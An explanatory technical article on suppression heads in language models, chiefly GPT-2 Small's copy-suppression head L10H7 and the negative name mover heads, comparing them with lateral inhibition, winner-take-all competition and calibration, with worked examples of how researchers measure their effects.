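# Suppression heads and inhibitory competition among candidate tokens in language models

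## What does it mean for a model to push a candidate token down?

Suppression heads are attention heads that lower the scores of particular words a language model might otherwise produce next. Attention heads carry information from earlier words of a text to the place where the model is making a prediction. Many of them effectively copy an earlier word by raising its score, and suppression heads do the reverse. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls them negative heads and defines them as heads that mainly reduce a model's confidence in particular completions. Some single neurons also lower scores. Since the probability that one word loses goes to the others, suppression looks a little like lateral inhibition in nervous systems, where activity for one option damps activity for the rest. Whether it works the same way depends on what lowering a score amounts to inside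 a model.

### Scores and probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

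p(i) = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the logit of token i. The software running the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position. Most tokens get almost no probability. The candidates are the few tokens that receive noticeable support at some point in the computation. The candidate with the highest score at a given point is the leader, and the others are its rivals.

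McDougall and colleagues use the phrase "All's fair in love and" as their example. The proverb ends in "war", but early parts of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, support "love" as the next word because it is already in the phrase. Suppose "love", "war" and "peace" are the only candidates, with invented logits of 3, 2 and 1. The table shows their probabilities before and after one or more of the logits change.

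| Change | Logits (love, war, peace) | Probabilities (love, war, peace) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| "love" falls by 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| "war" rises by 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| "war" and "peace" both rise by 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

Subtracting 1 from the logit of "love" removes its lead. "Peace" also becomes more probable, although its logit hasn't changed, and "war" remains 2.7 times as probable as "peace". If the logit of "war" rises instead, "love" loses twenty percentage points while its own logit stays at 3. Softmax makes tokens compete for probability in every language model, whatever the model's components do, so a fall in a token's probability does not show that any component suppressed it.

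The last row has the same probabilities as the row in which "love" fell, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the output of softmax unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that logits have no absolute scale. So a token can only be pushed down relative to something else, either a specific rival or the typical token in the vocabulary. When a head lowers one name's logit by 1 and leaves tens of thousands of others roughly unchanged, the arithmetic would also allow us to say that it raised all the others, though nobody describes it that way.

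### Where a logit comes from

To find out which component lowered a token's logit, researchers need to split the logit into contributions from each component. They can do this because of how transformers, the networks behind these models, are built. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block of neurons, and each of these adds its own vector. After the last layer, the model normalises the total and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The further the total points along a token's direction, the higher that token's logit.

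Since the total is a sum, the logit is a sum as well. Leaving the normalisation aside, and writing u(w) for the unembedding direction of token w:

logit(w) = embedding · u(w) + Σ head output · u(w) + Σ feed-forward output · u(w)

Each term is the direct effect of one component on one token, which is the amount the component adds to the token's logit, not counting its influence through later components. A negative term means the component pushes the token down. The same calculation works for a single neuron, whose contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed output vector.

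Each component can only add to the stream, so if the first nine layers have moved it towards "love", a later head can lower "love" only by adding a vector that points the other way. Adding such a vector does not by itself make the head part of a competition between candidates. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, saw hints that some heads and neurons read information from the stream and write back its negative just to free space for other uses, as a sort of memory management.

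An attention head has two parts, which one can study separately. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It compares the vector at the current position i with the vector at each position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = rᵢ W_QK rⱼᵀ / √d

where r stands for a residual stream vector, W_QK for a matrix that the model learned in training, and d for the head's internal dimension. A softmax over these scores gives attention weights a(i, j) that add up to 1. The output-value part determines what the head writes once it has looked. It multiplies each vector by a second learned matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

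head output at i = Σⱼ a(i, j) rⱼ W_OV

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the word "Mary", and W_OV turns the vector at "Mary" into one whose dot product with Mary's unembedding direction is +2. The head then adds 1.2 to Mary's logit, which makes it a copying head. If the sign of W_OV were reversed, the same attention would subtract 1.2. Copying is the common case, at least in very small models. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, though they treat the summary statistic behind this count with some caution.

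A token's logit can also fall without any head directly lowering it. If a copying head shifts its attention from "John" to "Mary", John's logit falls because the head stops adding to it. An earlier head may have caused the shift, in which case it lowered John's logit indirectly while having zero direct effect on it.

### A sentence with two candidates

Much of the evidence on suppression comes from one task, indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads an unfinished sentence, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and has to supply the missing name, which here is "Mary". A simple way to get the answer is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and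 100 English first names, each one token long, so the two names in a sentence can be compared fairly using one logit each.

Their main measure is the logit difference, here Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Under softmax, a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but the correct name's mean probability was only 49%, with much of the rest going to words that aren't names.

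In a variation on the task, those two measures changed by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned one of the names again. When it repeated the subject, John in the example, the logit difference hardly moved, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the mean probability of the correct name rose from 49% to 59%. Going by the 35-to-1 odds, John had started with only a percent or two, so nearly all of those ten points probably came from other tokens. Someone looking only at Mary's probability might have attributed the gain to competition between the names. When the extra sentence repeated the correct name instead ("Mary had a good day"), the simple rule no longer worked, since both names now occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases.

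### How researchers measure suppression

The choice of measure matters a good deal in work on negative heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that probability can overlook components that work against an answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, explains that a token demoted by a component and an average token can both have a probability near zero, so they look alike. In the table above, a fall of 1 in the logit lowered the probability of "love" from 0.67 to 0.42. The same fall takes a token from 0.001 to about 0.0004, which is easy to miss.

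Logit difference avoids this, since it changes in proportion to the logits. It also ignores components that raise both names equally, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it as the general choice. This is a drawback when studying suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the measure does not respond to anything that affects all the selected answers, so a head that lowered Mary and John by the same amount would show no effect, even if it took a lot of probability away from names in general. A smaller logit difference may also mean either that Mary went down or that John went up, so one has to look at the two logits separately to tell which.

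The logit lens estimates a model's prediction at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at that layer, as if later layers added nothing. McDougall and colleagues use it to see which tokens the model already favours at the point where a suppression head reads the stream. Some such measurement is needed to show that the head lowers a token that earlier layers had raised. But the lens assumes that intermediate layers encode information in the same way as the last one, and according to Ferrando and colleagues, it fails to give sensible predictions in some models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a refinement, the tuned lens, which learns a correction before the unembedding step and gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers.

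The formula for the logit left out normalisation, which rescales the whole stream, so the exact size of one component's contribution depends on all the others. Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, checked whether this spoils the simple calculation by repeating their logit-lens measurements with a method that takes normalisation into account. The results were largely similar but differed in magnitude.

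The alternative to reading off contributions is to interfere with the model and see what changes. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. They found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual average. Their reference sentences kept the templates but contained three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and none was the right answer. Averaging over these sentences keeps whatever is constant in a head's output, such as the fact that it writes some name, and removes what varies, such as which name it writes.

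Ablation measures the total effect of a component, including everything that later components do differently as a result. Sometimes those later components make up for part of the damage, which is called self-repair. Ferrando and colleagues warn that self-repair makes it hard to draw conclusions about the role of any one component.

To isolate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues devised path patching:

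1. They run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. They run the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored output from the first run, except that the head under study gets its output from the three-name version.
3. The model recomputes its feed-forward blocks and normalisation steps, but the other heads cannot react.
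4. They compute the logits from the resulting final vector and compare the logit difference with its original value.

If Mary's lead grows when the head loses its information about the sentence, the head had been reducing that lead, and if the lead shrinks, the head had been adding to it. The feed-forward blocks' outputs can change in response, so this version of a direct effect is slightly broader than the product of a head's output with an unembedding direction.

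Wang and colleagues ran this test on every head at the last position of the sentence. A few heads in the final layers strongly raised the score of "Mary", the correct answer, while two, which they named negative name mover heads, lowered it. "Mary" still nearly always scores higher than "John". In "All's fair in love and", the lowered token is the wrong one, which helps "war". The operation looks the same in both sentences, with a late component subtracting from the score of a token that earlier components had raised. This could be how the model selects one candidate over the others, or it could correct the model's confidence when copying has pushed scores too high, whichever candidate ends up in front.

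## How would winner selection differ from calibration?

In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalls that stray light in his laboratory often slowed the firing of the receptor he was recording from in a horseshoe crab's eye. Neighbouring receptors faced the light more directly and were inhibiting that receptor. This is lateral inhibition, in which activity for one option (here, light at one point) reduces activity for the others. In the horseshoe crab, neighbouring receptors inhibit each other, and cutting the nerve fibres that run sideways between them stops the inhibition.

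Hartline and Ratliff (1957), in *Inhibitory Interaction of Receptor Units in the Eye of Limulus*, recorded from two receptors at the same time. In one 1.5-second recording, receptor A fired 53 impulses when lit alone and receptor B fired 46. With both lights on, A fired 43 and B fired 35. Both lost activity, and A's lead grew from 7 impulses to 8. A simple equation describes the steady state:

r_A = e_A − K (r_B − r₀)

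Here e_A is A's firing rate with only its own light on, r_A and r_B are the two rates with both lights on, K is the strength of the inhibition, and r₀ is the threshold below which B has no effect on A. The equation for B has the same form. In larger groups, the inhibition from all the neighbours adds up, as Hartline and Ratliff (1958) found in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*. How much B inhibits A depends on B's output, not on the light falling on B, so when A slows B, it also weakens the inhibition it receives from B.

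Lateral inhibition can increase the difference between two signals without selecting a winner. Hartline describes enhancing contrast as one of its roles. Receptors in bright regions inhibit those in dim regions more than the reverse, which exaggerates edges. But the signals in the optic nerve still resemble the pattern of light on the eye, and neither receptor in the recording above came close to silence.

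### From a wider gap to a single winner

Winner-take-all is a stronger condition. *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (Maass, 2000) defines its hard form as a function that takes a list of numbers and outputs 1 for the largest and 0 for the rest. A looser form, k-winner-take-all, outputs 1 for each of the k largest. A soft form has graded outputs that reflect how each input ranks.

A model of decision-making, the leaky competing accumulator, shows how lateral inhibition can turn into winner-take-all. Usher and McClelland introduced it in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001), and Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, analyse it in detail. In the kind of experiment it describes, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift in the same direction, and moves its eyes to indicate which direction that is. One accumulator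 gathers evidence for each direction. With two options and no noise, their activities A and B change over time as follows:

dA/dt = I_A − kA − βB

dB/dt = I_B − kB − βA

Each activity grows with its input I, decays at rate k, and falls by β times the activity of the other. The model also stops activity from going below zero, because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the gap changes:

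d(A − B)/dt = (I_A − I_B) + (β − k)(A − B)

When β is smaller than k, the last term counteracts the gap more strongly as the gap grows, and the gap settles at (I_A − I_B)/(k − β). When β is larger than k, the same term widens the gap faster as the gap grows, and only the floor at zero stops it. The table shows the final activities for inputs of 1.1 and 1.0 and a decay rate of 1, with both activities starting at zero.

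| Inhibition β | Final A | Final B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

At β = 0.5, inhibition lowers both activities but doubles the gap between them. B loses 0.4 and A loses only 0.3, because A is stronger and inhibits B more than B inhibits A. The two receptors in the crab's eye behaved similarly. At β = 2, B falls to zero and stops inhibiting A, so A returns to 1.1, the activity it would have alone.

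The option with the larger input doesn't always win at β = 2. If B starts more than 0.1 ahead, its lead grows, and the system ends with A at 0 and B at 1.0. Strong inhibition therefore gives more weight to early evidence, as Bogacz and colleagues point out, while strong decay gives more weight to recent evidence. When β equals k, early and late evidence count equally. Usher and McClelland tested people for these patterns and found some who showed each one.

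### Words that win without inhibition

Theories of word recognition apply the same idea to words, which are closer to a language model's candidates. Reading CORK partly activates similar words such as WORK, COOK and CORN. Many psycholinguists think these candidates then inhibit one another until one is clearly ahead, a process they call lexical competition.

*Multilink* (Dijkstra, Wahl and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of how bilinguals recognise and translate words. Each word has one unit for its spelling and one for its sound, and both connect to a unit for its meaning. The original version of the model had no lateral inhibition, but *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (van Geffen, 2020) reports that it already produced "impressive results". Given DOG, the model also activated the similar Dutch words DAG and DOM, but the right word was still the most active.

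When van Geffen added lateral inhibition, DAG and DOM faded as DOG grew stronger, and the model's timing matched human reaction times better in a study of words with many similar neighbours. But inhibition alone did not make the model choose correctly in every task. For example, "room" is both an English word and the Dutch word for cream. When asked to translate it, the model activated both meanings and the sounds of the English and Dutch words for each. Inhibition among them could not determine which was the translation, so van Geffen had to add a separate component that kept track of the task.

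Experiments on people have also had mixed results. In *Orthographic and semantic priming effects in neighbour cognates*, participants briefly saw a Dutch word before an English one. If similar words inhibit each other, seeing "neus" (nose) should make "news" harder to recognise, but the study found no such effect.

A candidate can win even if no candidate inhibits the others. With both decay and inhibition set to zero, the accumulator equations describe a race in which each option gathers its own evidence and the first to reach a threshold wins. A language model nearly always has one token with the highest logit, whether or not its candidates inhibited one another.

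### Competition without a loop

The accumulators keep adjusting to one another until they settle, and so do the crab's receptors. A transformer layer has no such loop, because all its heads read the same residual stream and none can respond to what another is writing. Text generation does form a loop, since each new token becomes part of the input, but by then the model has already produced that token.

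Mutual inhibition could still happen over several layers, with each layer responding to the result of the one before. Maass notes that a feed-forward circuit can reproduce t steps of a looped circuit if it has a separate copy of every unit for each step. Suppose each layer carried out one step of the accumulator model, covering half a unit of time. With the inputs above and β = 2, B would reach zero at the sixth step. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so depth alone doesn't rule this out. But the negative name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found are in the final layers, so few layers remain for further rounds of inhibition.

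A single round of inhibition can also widen a gap. If two options have activities of 1.1 and 1.0, subtracting half of each from the other (β = 0.5) leaves 0.6 and 0.45, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.15. Alongside the accumulator model, Bogacz and colleagues describe a similar design in which the evidence for one option directly inhibits the accumulator for the other. One round multiplies the gap by 1 + β, and the gap then stops growing, although a large enough β could push the weaker option below zero.

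Inside an attention head, competition comes from the softmax over positions. Suppose a copying head compares only two names, with an attention score of 2 for "Mary" and 1 for "John". The head puts 0.73 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.27 on "John". If Mary's score rises to 3, John's share drops to 0.12 and the head adds less to John's logit, even though John's own score hasn't changed. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced this softmax with a hard winner-take-all rule, which they describe as an extremely sparse form of softmax, in networks whose units communicate by spikes. In both versions, the competitors are positions in the text, so a candidate that has not yet appeared there, such as "war" in "All's fair in love and", can't take part directly.

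A language model may also not need full winner-take-all. The software that runs the model can take the highest logit at the end, so the network doesn't have to suppress every other candidate itself. Some circuits need many units to select a winner. Maass proved that a feed-forward circuit of simple threshold units needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n units to pick out the largest of n numbers (for n of 3 or more), or 5,050 units for 100 names. This bound doesn't apply to transformers, because they contain other kinds of units.

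A negative contribution is weaker evidence of competition in a transformer than it would be in a brain. At most 15% of the neurons in the cortex are inhibitory, according to Maass, and only those can reduce the activity of others. In a transformer, any head or neuron can raise some tokens and lower others.

### What calibration changes

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often its predictions are right. For example, of all the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% are the actual next token. An overconfident model is right less often than its probabilities imply.

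The simplest correction divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature:

p(i) = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Dividing all the logits by T doesn't change their ranking, but it changes the gap between any two of them from xₐ − x_b to (xₐ − x_b)/T. Dividing the earlier invented logits for "love", "war" and "peace" (3, 2 and 1) by 2 changes their probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Suppose a model gives its leading token a probability of 0.67 in 100 sentences like this one, and that token is right in 51 of them. After the division, the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but if it always outputs the leading token, it is still right in 51 sentences.

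In this example, dividing the logits by 2 lowers "love" by 1.5, "war" by 1 and "peace" by 0.5. The leading token loses the most, whereas in the accumulator model the weaker option lost more. A component that corrects overconfidence should therefore lower the leading token's logit the most. Entropy neurons come close to a temperature adjustment, because they change how spread out the distribution is but barely affect the ranking.

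An attention head that lowers the logit of one particular token can change which token ranks first. If "love" leads "war" by 1, subtracting 0.5 from the logit for "love" narrows the lead to 0.5, but subtracting 1.5 puts "war" ahead. Such a head might improve calibration over a large body of text and still change the top token when the leading logits are close.

### Four tests for a suppressing component

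The accumulator and the temperature formula predict different effects from a suppressing component. A third possibility is that the component corrects other heads' naive copying of earlier words, whether or not the copied token is ahead. The four tests in the table are provisional and derived from the arithmetic above, not from a published standard. In the table, A and B are any two candidate tokens.

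| Test | Selection by inhibition | Calibration of an overconfident model | Correction of naive copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the component lower the leader or the rivals most? | The rivals | The leader | The copied token, wherever it ranks |
| Does more support for A increase the suppression of B? | Yes | Not at a fixed temperature | No, and it may reduce it |
| Does the gap between leader and rival grow or shrink? | It grows | It shrinks | It shrinks if the copied token leads and grows if it trails |
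| Does removing the component change the top token? | Yes, in close contests | Rarely; mostly the probabilities change | Sometimes, in favour of the copied token |

Comparing a component's direct effects on the leader and on each rival, relative to its effect on a typical vocabulary token, shows which one it lowers most. The leader is the candidate that is ahead when the component reads the residual stream, which may not be the correct answer. A component that always lowers the correct name could therefore be lowering the leader in some sentences and a rival in others.

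The effect of A on B is the most specific sign of lateral inhibition. In the accumulator model with β = 0.5, raising A's input from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers B from 0.6 to 0.53, although B's input stays the same. A researcher could look for this in a language model by adding a little of A's unembedding direction to the residual stream just before the component and checking whether the component's direct effect on B becomes more negative. The measurement has to use logits, because softmax lowers B's probability whenever A's logit rises.

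A head that corrects naive copying could show the opposite. Suppose it attends equally to two names in the text, A and B, and lowers the logit of each in proportion to its attention. If stronger support for A raises the head's attention score for A by 1, its attention shifts from 0.50 on each name to 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B. The head then lowers A's logit more than before and B's only about half as much.

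Measuring the gap before and after the component distinguishes selection from calibration only when the model was overconfident. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which widens the gap as selection would. For example, dividing the logits 3, 2 and 1 by 0.5 raises the probability of "love" from 0.67 to 0.87 and doubles its logit lead over "war". The test of A's effect on B can still distinguish the two if the temperature is fixed, because support for "love" then has no effect on the logit of "war". If the temperature depends on how confident the model is, that test is also less clear, because support for A can then change every logit.

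Removing a component is the most direct test of whether it affects the model's choice, but a negative result doesn't rule out lateral inhibition. Without inhibition, the accumulators settle at 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B, so A is still ahead. The wider gap that inhibition produces matters only if something later favours B. If a later layer adds 0.15 to B, A still leads 0.8 to 0.75 with inhibition at β = 0.5, but trails 1.1 to 1.15 without it. Self-repair can also hide a component's influence.

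Correcting naive copying can also improve calibration, since a model that copies too readily will be overconfident about repeated words. McDougall and colleagues attribute both effects to the copy-suppression head they studied. To test whether a component responds to copying or to overconfidence, one can compare sentences in which the leading token is equally far ahead but repeats an earlier word in only some of them. A general correction for overconfidence should lower the leading token's score in all of these sentences, while a correction for copying should lower it only in those with the repetition.

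## Which heads write against the likely answer, and how do they do it?

Researchers found heads that write against a likely answer on two tasks, and only later worked out what those heads had in common. In the first task, a model continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and "Barack" comes up again, an induction head attends from the second "Barack" back to "Obama" and raises the logit of "Obama". According to McDougall and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues (2022) also found heads that respond to the same kind of repetition by lowering the logit of the token that came next the first time. Olsson's team called these "anti-copying prefix search" heads, and McDougall's team renamed them anti-induction heads.

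The second task was indirect object identification, with "Mary" as the correct name and "John" as the repeated subject. Wang and colleagues ran path patching on GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and found three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, that add substantially to Mary's lead over John. (L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) The two negative name mover heads are L10H7 and L11H10.

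To test whether the heads treat other names the same way, Wang and colleagues gave each head a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first feed-forward block, multiplied it by the head's W_OV matrix and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. The name movers scored above 95%, and an average head scored below 20%. For the negative heads, they first reversed the sign of W_OV, so a high score means the head strongly lowers the name's logit. The negative heads scored 98% on this negative copy score, compared with 12% for an average head.

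Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", but did not test the idea. It was plausible because extra confidence can increase the training loss. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model raises its probability for "Mary" from 0.90 to 0.99. If "Mary" is right, the loss falls by about 0.10. If the only other candidate is right, its probability has dropped from 0.10 to 0.01, so the loss rises by 2.3. The extra confidence therefore increases the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

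### The name they lower is the correct one

The negative heads mainly lower the logit of "Mary" rather than that of "John", the repeated subject that the model has to avoid answering. Path patching either head therefore increased Mary's lead.

Wang and colleagues also removed the two heads from a reduced version of the model. They had identified a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task, and they mean-ablated all the heads outside it. The table shows the circuit's average logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

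| Negative heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | about 3.10 |
| L11H10 | 3.13 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Without the two heads, a typical sentence has odds of about 59 to 1 in favour of the correct name, up from about 22 to 1. L11H10 makes almost no difference while L10H7 is present, but it reduces the lead by 0.80 when L10H7 is removed. L11H10 is one layer later, so it reads a residual stream that L10H7 has already changed. These results would make sense if L11H10 responds to how strongly the model still favours "Mary" at that point.

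The heads probably shrink the logit difference by lowering the correct name's logit, not by raising that of "John". Like the name movers, they attend to the correct name, but their W_OV matrices turn a name into a vector that lowers that name's logit. A different group, the S-Inhibition heads, works against "John" by steering the name movers' attention away from it.

McDougall and colleagues then showed why the negative heads attend to "Mary". They replaced the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with output from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. So the negative heads attend more to "Mary", and lower it, because the name movers have already raised it.

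### From the predicted word back to its source

McDougall and colleagues propose that L10H7 does the same thing in all kinds of text, and they call it copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", it has three steps:

1. By the time the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, earlier components have already raised "love" as the next token.
2. L10H7's query at "and" reflects that prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
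3. The head's W_OV matrix turns the vector at "love" into one that points against love's unembedding direction, and the logit of "love" falls.

In a blog post accompanying the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 Small continues the phrase with "love" when they ablate L10H7, so the head changes the model's top prediction in this sentence. None of the three steps involves "war", which ranks above "love" only because the head lowers the score of "love".

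To see how often this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They ranked completions by how much the model's loss rose without L10H7 and sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- one of the model's ten leading predictions just before L10H7 was a token already in the text;
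- that token was among the two to which L10H7 attended most;
- it was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three criteria. In one, a passage about "easy-to-guess Adobe" passwords, the model was about to repeat "Adobe" where the text continued with "passwords". In another, about a university in Beijing, the head made a second "Beijing" less likely where the text continued with "Northeastern". The sample was drawn from cases where the head helped most, so the 80% is little evidence of how it behaves at the many positions where it has a small effect or does harm.

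L10H7 could also work indirectly, by changing what later components do. McDougall and colleagues ablated the direct and indirect paths separately. Ablating the direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Most of the head's benefit to the loss therefore comes from what it writes directly to the logits.

### What the head writes

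The strongest evidence for step 3 comes from the head's weights, which one can examine without running the model on any text. If the head puts all its attention on token t, the amount it adds to the logit of token w is

effect of t on w = e(t) W_OV · u(w)

Here u(w) is the unembedding direction of w, as before, and e(t) is a vector that represents t without any context. McDougall and colleagues take e(t) from the output of GPT-2 Small's first feed-forward block, because later parts of the model seem to rely on that output more than on the original embedding. When they deleted the original embedding just after that block, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

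Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives a square table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A miniature version with invented numbers might look like this:

| Effect on the logit of | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "peace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| "war" | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| "peace" | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 |

The diagonal entries show how attending to a token affects the prediction of that same token. They would be large and positive in a copying head, but in a copy-suppression head they should be the most negative entries in their columns.

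In the real table for L10H7, where each column has about 50,000 entries, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens. It is among the most negative 5% for 98.86% of tokens, though that threshold is much looser, at about 2,500 entries. Still, the head lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to, whether or not that token is a name.

This calculation assumes that the head attends to one token and that the vector there contains only that token's identity. In real text, attention is spread out and the vectors also contain context. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected cases from OpenWebText in which L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

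In 42% of the cases, the attended token was in the top ten but a different token was in first place. In 90% of those, the first-placed token was a variant of the attended one. It differed in capitalisation, in whether it began with a space, or in being singular or plural, or it shared the same root, as "drive" and "driver" do. GPT-2's vocabulary also splits some words into pieces, so a piece such as "keley" counted as related to "Berkeley". In one passage the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison". In another, where the next word was "sealing", it attended to "Wrap" and lowered "wrapping".

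Similar words have similar unembedding directions, so a head that writes against one word also lowers the other's score to some extent. The average cosine similarity between the two tokens in these cases was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction. McDougall and colleagues think this overlap explains only part of the effect. They suggest the head suppresses a word together with its variants, which they call semantic copy suppression. The term is broader than their rules, which count only forms of the same word as related, so "car" and "automobile" would not qualify.

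The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, including "of", "that", "the", "in" and "to". This fits the idea that the head counteracts copying. A text that has mentioned Berkeley is more likely than other texts to mention it later, so copying "Berkeley" is useful but sometimes wrong. An earlier "of" is little evidence that another will follow, so earlier heads would gain little by copying it. But function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model less confident when it predicts them. If so, the weaker suppression of function words fits equally well with the idea that L10H7 reduces overconfidence.

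### Where the head attends

Step 2 requires the head to find the word that the model is about to predict. A similar calculation tests this:

score of t when the model predicts p = u(p) W_QK e(t)ᵀ

The query is now the unembedding direction of a single token p, as if the residual stream contained only a strong prediction of p. The key is the context-free vector for t. This gives another table, with a row for each predicted token and a column for each token that might appear in the text. In 95.72% of the rows, the highest score is on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. For example, if the stream predicts "love", the token "love" would score highest in the whole vocabulary.

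McDougall and colleagues had to rule out a simpler explanation. GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The direction that represents a prediction of "love" is therefore also the direction with which the word "love" enters the model. L10H7 might just match similar vectors, in which case it would attend to earlier copies of the current word and could pass this test without responding to predictions.

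As a control, the researchers also used the context-free vector for the query, so that the query represented the current word instead of the predicted one. If L10H7 merely matched similar vectors, it should have done at least as well on this version, but the diagonal entries ranked much lower. L3H0, a duplicate token head that attends to earlier copies of the current word, showed the reverse pattern. The test also distinguishes L10H7 from the name movers, for which the matching token's median rank was never better than 561st, whichever vectors the researchers used for the queries and keys.

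This makes it likely that L10H7 distinguishes the predicted word from the current one, as the mechanism requires. At "and", the current word doesn't help the head find "love". But the calculation uses a pure unembedding direction as the query, and a real residual stream contains much more than that.

### How much of the head does this explain?

To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. If the model's predictions hardly change, the removed behaviour can't have mattered much.

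The copy-suppression-preserving ablation restricts the head in two ways. To restrict the output, it splits what the head writes into one vector for each earlier token. It keeps only the component of each vector along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if the component is negative. When the head attends to "love", its output can then lower the logit of "love", and it affects other tokens only to the extent that their unembedding directions overlap with that of "love".

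The restriction on attention keeps the contributions from only the top 5% of earlier tokens, ranked by how strongly the model predicts each of them just before L10H7, as measured with the logit lens. It replaces the other contributions with averages. At "and", the model strongly predicts "love" but not "in", so the restriction keeps the contribution from "love" and replaces the one from "in".

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and π′ is the distribution after an ablation, then

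D(π ‖ π′) = Σᵢ π(i) log [π(i) / π′(i)]

This is zero when the two are identical. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText, once for the restricted head (D_CSPA) and once for a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect (D_MA). The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 100% would mean that restricting the head doesn't change the model's predictions, and 0% would mean that it changes them as much as ablating the head does.

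| Restriction on L10H7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

In the 1% of completions where ablating the head changed the predictions most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1% of its effect, so the account works best in these cases.

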